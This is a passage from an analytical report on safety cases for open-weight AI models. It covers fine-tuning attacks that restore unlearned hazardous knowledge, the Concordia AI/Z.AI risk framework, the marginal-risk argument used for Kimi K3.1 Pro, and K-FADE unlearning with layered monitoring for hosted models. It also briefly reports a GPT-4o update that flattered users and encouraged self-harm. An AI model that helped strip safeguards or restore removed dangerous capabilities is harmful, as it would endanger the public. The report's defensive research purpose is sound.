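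An attacker needs more skill to retrain a model of this size than a 7-billion-parameter model, because few people can run a training job across hundreds of chips. Retraining the smaller model takes little skill, since public software automates most of the process. The attacker still has to notice when a run has failed because of bad settings, and the experiments by Qi and colleagues on TAR suggest that this takes some experience.

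The best argument for filtering as a barrier is therefore that an attacker can restore the filtered model only with text that contains the missing knowledge, and has to recognise that text. The RMU model can be restored with harmless text that anybody can download. Anyone expert enough to choose the right text may also have less need of the model, in which case the barrier would mainly affect novices, who are the main concern in many biological safety cases.

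Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data would hold attackers back, and whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier at all. Like Proud and Fram, they think developers can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

One attacker can also pay the cost on behalf of many others. If $N$ people use the restored copy, the cost per user is

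$$\frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{computing}} + C_{\text{skill}}}{N}$$

Suppose an attacker spends about $200,000 on data, as much as the WMDP questions cost to write, and $2,550 on computing, and works for nothing. If 1,000 people download the result, the attack has cost about $200 per user, and the users may pay nothing. An estimate of the attack's cost therefore matters most for the first attacker, because everyone else can use the result if that person shares it.

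### What a developer loses by releasing the weights

A company that finds a fault in a hosted model can withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and it went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies would still work even if OpenAI stopped distributing the model. Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

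Releasing a model's weights changes how long its safety case has to hold. Clymer and colleagues define the deployment window as the period in which the system operates, and would have regulators reassess the system before extending that window. An open-weight model operates for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to monitor whether a safety case still holds and to revoke approval if new evidence undermines it. For an open-weight model, revoking approval would come too late to affect people who already have the weights.

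After an open release, the developer also loses much of the evidence that could show the safety case to be wrong. The provider of a hosted model can look for suspicious requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it or trace most misuse to a source, so a lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that nobody had recovered the unlearned knowledge.

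People share modified copies of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of these text models to disable their safeguards. Most of those changes remove refusals rather than restore unlearned knowledge, but an attacker could share a model with restored knowledge in the same way.

### Actor tiers and release zones

In November 2026, two Chinese organisations proposed a way to take these differences into account. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for models whose abilities approach or match the frontier in areas such as cyber offence and biology. They sort potential users into four tiers:

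| Tier | What its members can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model as it is, with published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools |
| Skilled developers | Use LoRA and public editing tools on a single machine |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune all the weights and build systems of agents |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's |

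The tiers make an attack budget easier to state. An inability argument based on RMU fails against skilled developers, because the attack takes only a short fine-tuning run on harmless text, which they can easily do. Skilled developers also have the resources to attack the 7-billion-parameter filtered model, but they may lack the text the attack requires. An inability argument based on this model fails against anyone with both that text and modest technical skill, who could belong to any of the three upper tiers. A developer should therefore specify the attacker's access to data separately from the tier.

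Concordia AI and Z.AI stress that an open release reaches all four tiers at once, and that a professional team can strip out safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. They conclude that the level of ability that counts as dangerous should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. To set that threshold, they consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what those people could gain from it, and how well society could withstand the harm. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This is flexible, but two honest reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same model.

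The verdict places a model in one of three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model in full. For the yellow zone, where the risk is tolerable only with further measures, the recommended option is a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or hosting through an interface while the developer evaluates the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release.

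To be in the green zone, a model must pose an acceptable risk both as released and after modifications such as malicious fine-tuning. If an RMU model scores 30% on a test of hazardous knowledge and 62% after a brief attack, the developer must judge it by its capabilities after the attack. Unlearning that does not survive fine-tuning therefore cannot move a model into the green zone. Filtering the training data might, if the developer can show that the relevant attackers do not have the removed text.

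In their framework, Concordia AI and Z.AI broadly agree with this assessment of the two methods. They describe filtering as one of the most durable defences available, though not a complete one, because people can supply the missing information through search tools. They write that unlearning methods have obscured hazardous knowledge rather than removed it, and that even successful unlearning may not be enough for a model that learns well from its prompt. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call tamper-resistant training promising but so far hard to achieve robustly.

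The safety case should also state the uncertainty about safeguards. Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to report wider margins for the remaining risk of an open-weight model than for the same model behind an interface.

### Comparing a release with what attackers already have

A model can be safe to release even if its unlearning fails completely. If attackers can already get the same help from another model, a search engine or a textbook, the release may add very little risk. Developers call this added risk marginal risk.

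Suppose, with invented numbers, that an existing open-weight model scores 62% on a test of hazardous biology after fine-tuning. A developer's new model scores 28% after unlearning, and 63% after an attacker restores the lost knowledge. Releasing the new model would raise the best score available to attackers by one percentage point. That increase may be acceptable, but the safety argument would be the same without the unlearning.

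This is a serious argument for release because it would make little sense to give up the benefits of open weights to deny attackers something they already have. Researchers need weights to study how models work, hospitals and companies can run an open-weight model without sending private data to a provider, and security teams can use one to inspect their own systems. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, Bengio and colleagues accept that such benefits may outweigh the additional risk of releasing weights openly.

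Concordia AI and Z.AI use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. They ask for the most intensive testing, including outside audits, when an open-weight model would exceed the best closed models. They ask for standard evaluations when it would match those models, and lighter measures when it would fall well below them.

Comparing a new open-weight model with a closed one can mislead if the models are not equally available. The closed model may score higher, but its provider can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. An attacker who switches to the open model may escape these controls, even if the new model is no more capable. A fair comparison would measure what an attacker can get from the closed model with its safeguards working and from the open weights after modifying them.

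Judging each release by its marginal risk can also make a long series of releases look harmless, as Wallace and colleagues warned. If ten developers each in turn raise the best available score by one point, the 62% in the example becomes 72%, although each developer could say that its own model made little difference. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend reviewing the cumulative trend periodically. A developer who relies on marginal risk should therefore also state an absolute level of ability above which they would not release a model, whatever others had already released.

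### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used both data removal and marginal risk to justify an open-weight release in autumn 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes a pretrained model's behaviour and skills, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. With more of this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

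*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the hacking ability to security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept general coding tasks.

It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model got the source code and compiled version of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, plus a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The test included flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results, along with those of the earlier Kimi K3 and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

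| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points without the data removal and by 47.7 points with it, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Allowing three attempts may hide some of the effect, because a weaker model gets more chances to succeed. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the two versions of K3.1 Pro would succeed on about 54% and 42% of single attempts. The gap would then be 12 points instead of 9.5, but the released model would still be good at hacking.

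The modest effect is not a fair test of filtering pretraining data, because Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had already been pretrained. Removing data at that stage could not undo what K3 had learned in pretraining. A model may also learn to exploit flaws from ordinary programming, and Casper and colleagues had already questioned whether filtering could separate that ability from general programming skill. Moonshot's result supports their concern, although a filter applied from the start of pretraining might have had a larger effect.

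It is also unclear whether the reduction would survive further training. Neither Maier nor AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) mentions any attempt by Moonshot to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability they had hidden in a model, and reinforcement learning tends to work best when a model already succeeds fairly often. There is little reason to expect the missing 9.5 points to be much of an obstacle to a well-equipped attacker. The data removal therefore can't support an inability argument, because 81% is far from inability and the durability of the reduction is untested.

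Moonshot based its case on marginal risk instead. AsiaOne reports that the company does not want its open weights to push the frontier of hacking ability. According to Maier, Moonshot says the model remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company also argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines.

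The UK government's AI Security Institute has since tested the model on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model tries to carry out an attack. The Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new ranges, and was the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed the hardest range. The Institute had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking, and concludes that this gap has broadly held.

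These results support Moonshot's claim that it did not extend the frontier, but they also show the limits of that claim as a standard for release. If closed models keep improving and open-weight ones follow a few months behind, a developer can meet the standard every time while the hacking ability available to anyone keeps rising. The delay gives defenders some time to prepare, so a developer making this kind of safety case should explain what defenders need to do in that time and whether they are likely to manage it.

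Z.AI took a more gradual approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then gave wider access through an interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot also offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and interface before publishing the weights, but it had promised from the start to publish them within about two weeks. That schedule left little time for outside testers to find a problem and for Moonshot to act on it.

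Z.AI helped to write the framework that presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, so this is not an independent endorsement. A staged release doesn't make the final weights harder to modify. Its value for a safety case depends on what the developer does before the last stage. For an unlearned model, the developer could give outside testers the weights under secure conditions, have them try to restore the removed knowledge, and cancel the release if they succeed. The testers could not do this through an ordinary interface.

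### Unlearning in a hosted model

Unlearning needs to do much less when the model stays on a company's servers, because the provider can combine it with refusals, filters on requests and answers, identity checks and monitoring. Customers may still be able to fine-tune a private version of the model by submitting training data through an interface. This can undo ordinary unlearning, but the provider controls the fine-tuned weights and can repeat the edit.

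McKinney and colleagues designed a method called K-FADE that makes this cheap. The developer takes a few steps of the form

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,G^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_F(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{L}_F$ rises as forget-set text becomes less probable, so its gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_F$ points toward forgetting. The matrix $G$ measures how strongly each small change in the weights would alter the model's predictions on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step smaller in directions that would alter those predictions and larger in directions that would not. The full matrix is far too large to store, so the method uses an approximation.

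On Zephyr-7B, K-FADE lowered the biology score from 64.3% to 30.1% and MMLU by just over a point, both about as much as RMU did. But across 30,000 everyday instructions, K-FADE changed the model's predictions slightly more than half as much as RMU. A provider with many kinds of customers would value that, because an average exam score may not reflect damage to ordinary use.

To repeat the edit after a customer's fine-tuning, the provider adds the saved change in the weights:

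$$\theta_{\text{served}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose unlearning moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.42, and the customer's training moved it from 0.50 to 0.53. The provider subtracts 0.08 from the customer's version and serves 0.45. Doing this for every weight takes almost no computing power, because the provider has already calculated the differences.

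McKinney and colleagues tried this after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, on harmless biology papers and on a small part of the forget set. Adding the saved change lowered the biology score again in each case, even just after the model had trained on the hazardous text. It worked better for K-FADE than for RMU or ELM, but it did not always restore the full effect. They did not test customers who know that the provider will repeat the edit and who choose their training data to counteract it. A provider should test this case before relying on the method.

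An attacker who holds the weights has no reason to add the edit back, and without this repair K-FADE is no more suitable for an open release than RMU. Fine-tuning on related papers for 200 steps restored nearly all of the biology score, and McKinney and colleagues state that the method does not effectively defend open-weight models.

For a hosted model, the developer would use K-FADE in a control argument, as one measure among several. If K-FADE stops nine in ten harmful requests and a monitor catches nine in ten of the rest, one in a hundred gets through. This holds only if the two fail independently. If a customer disguises a request well enough to get past the monitor, the same wording may also get past K-FADE, so the developer has to test the layers together.

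The control argument also assumes that the weights stay on the provider's servers. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to justify such assumptions about the deployment before making arguments about the model itself. If someone steals the weights, the provider can no longer repeat the edit or monitor requests, leaving only the protections that an open-weight release would have. A provider that considers theft plausible should therefore test the unlearned model against fine-tuning as thoroughly as it would before publishing the weights.
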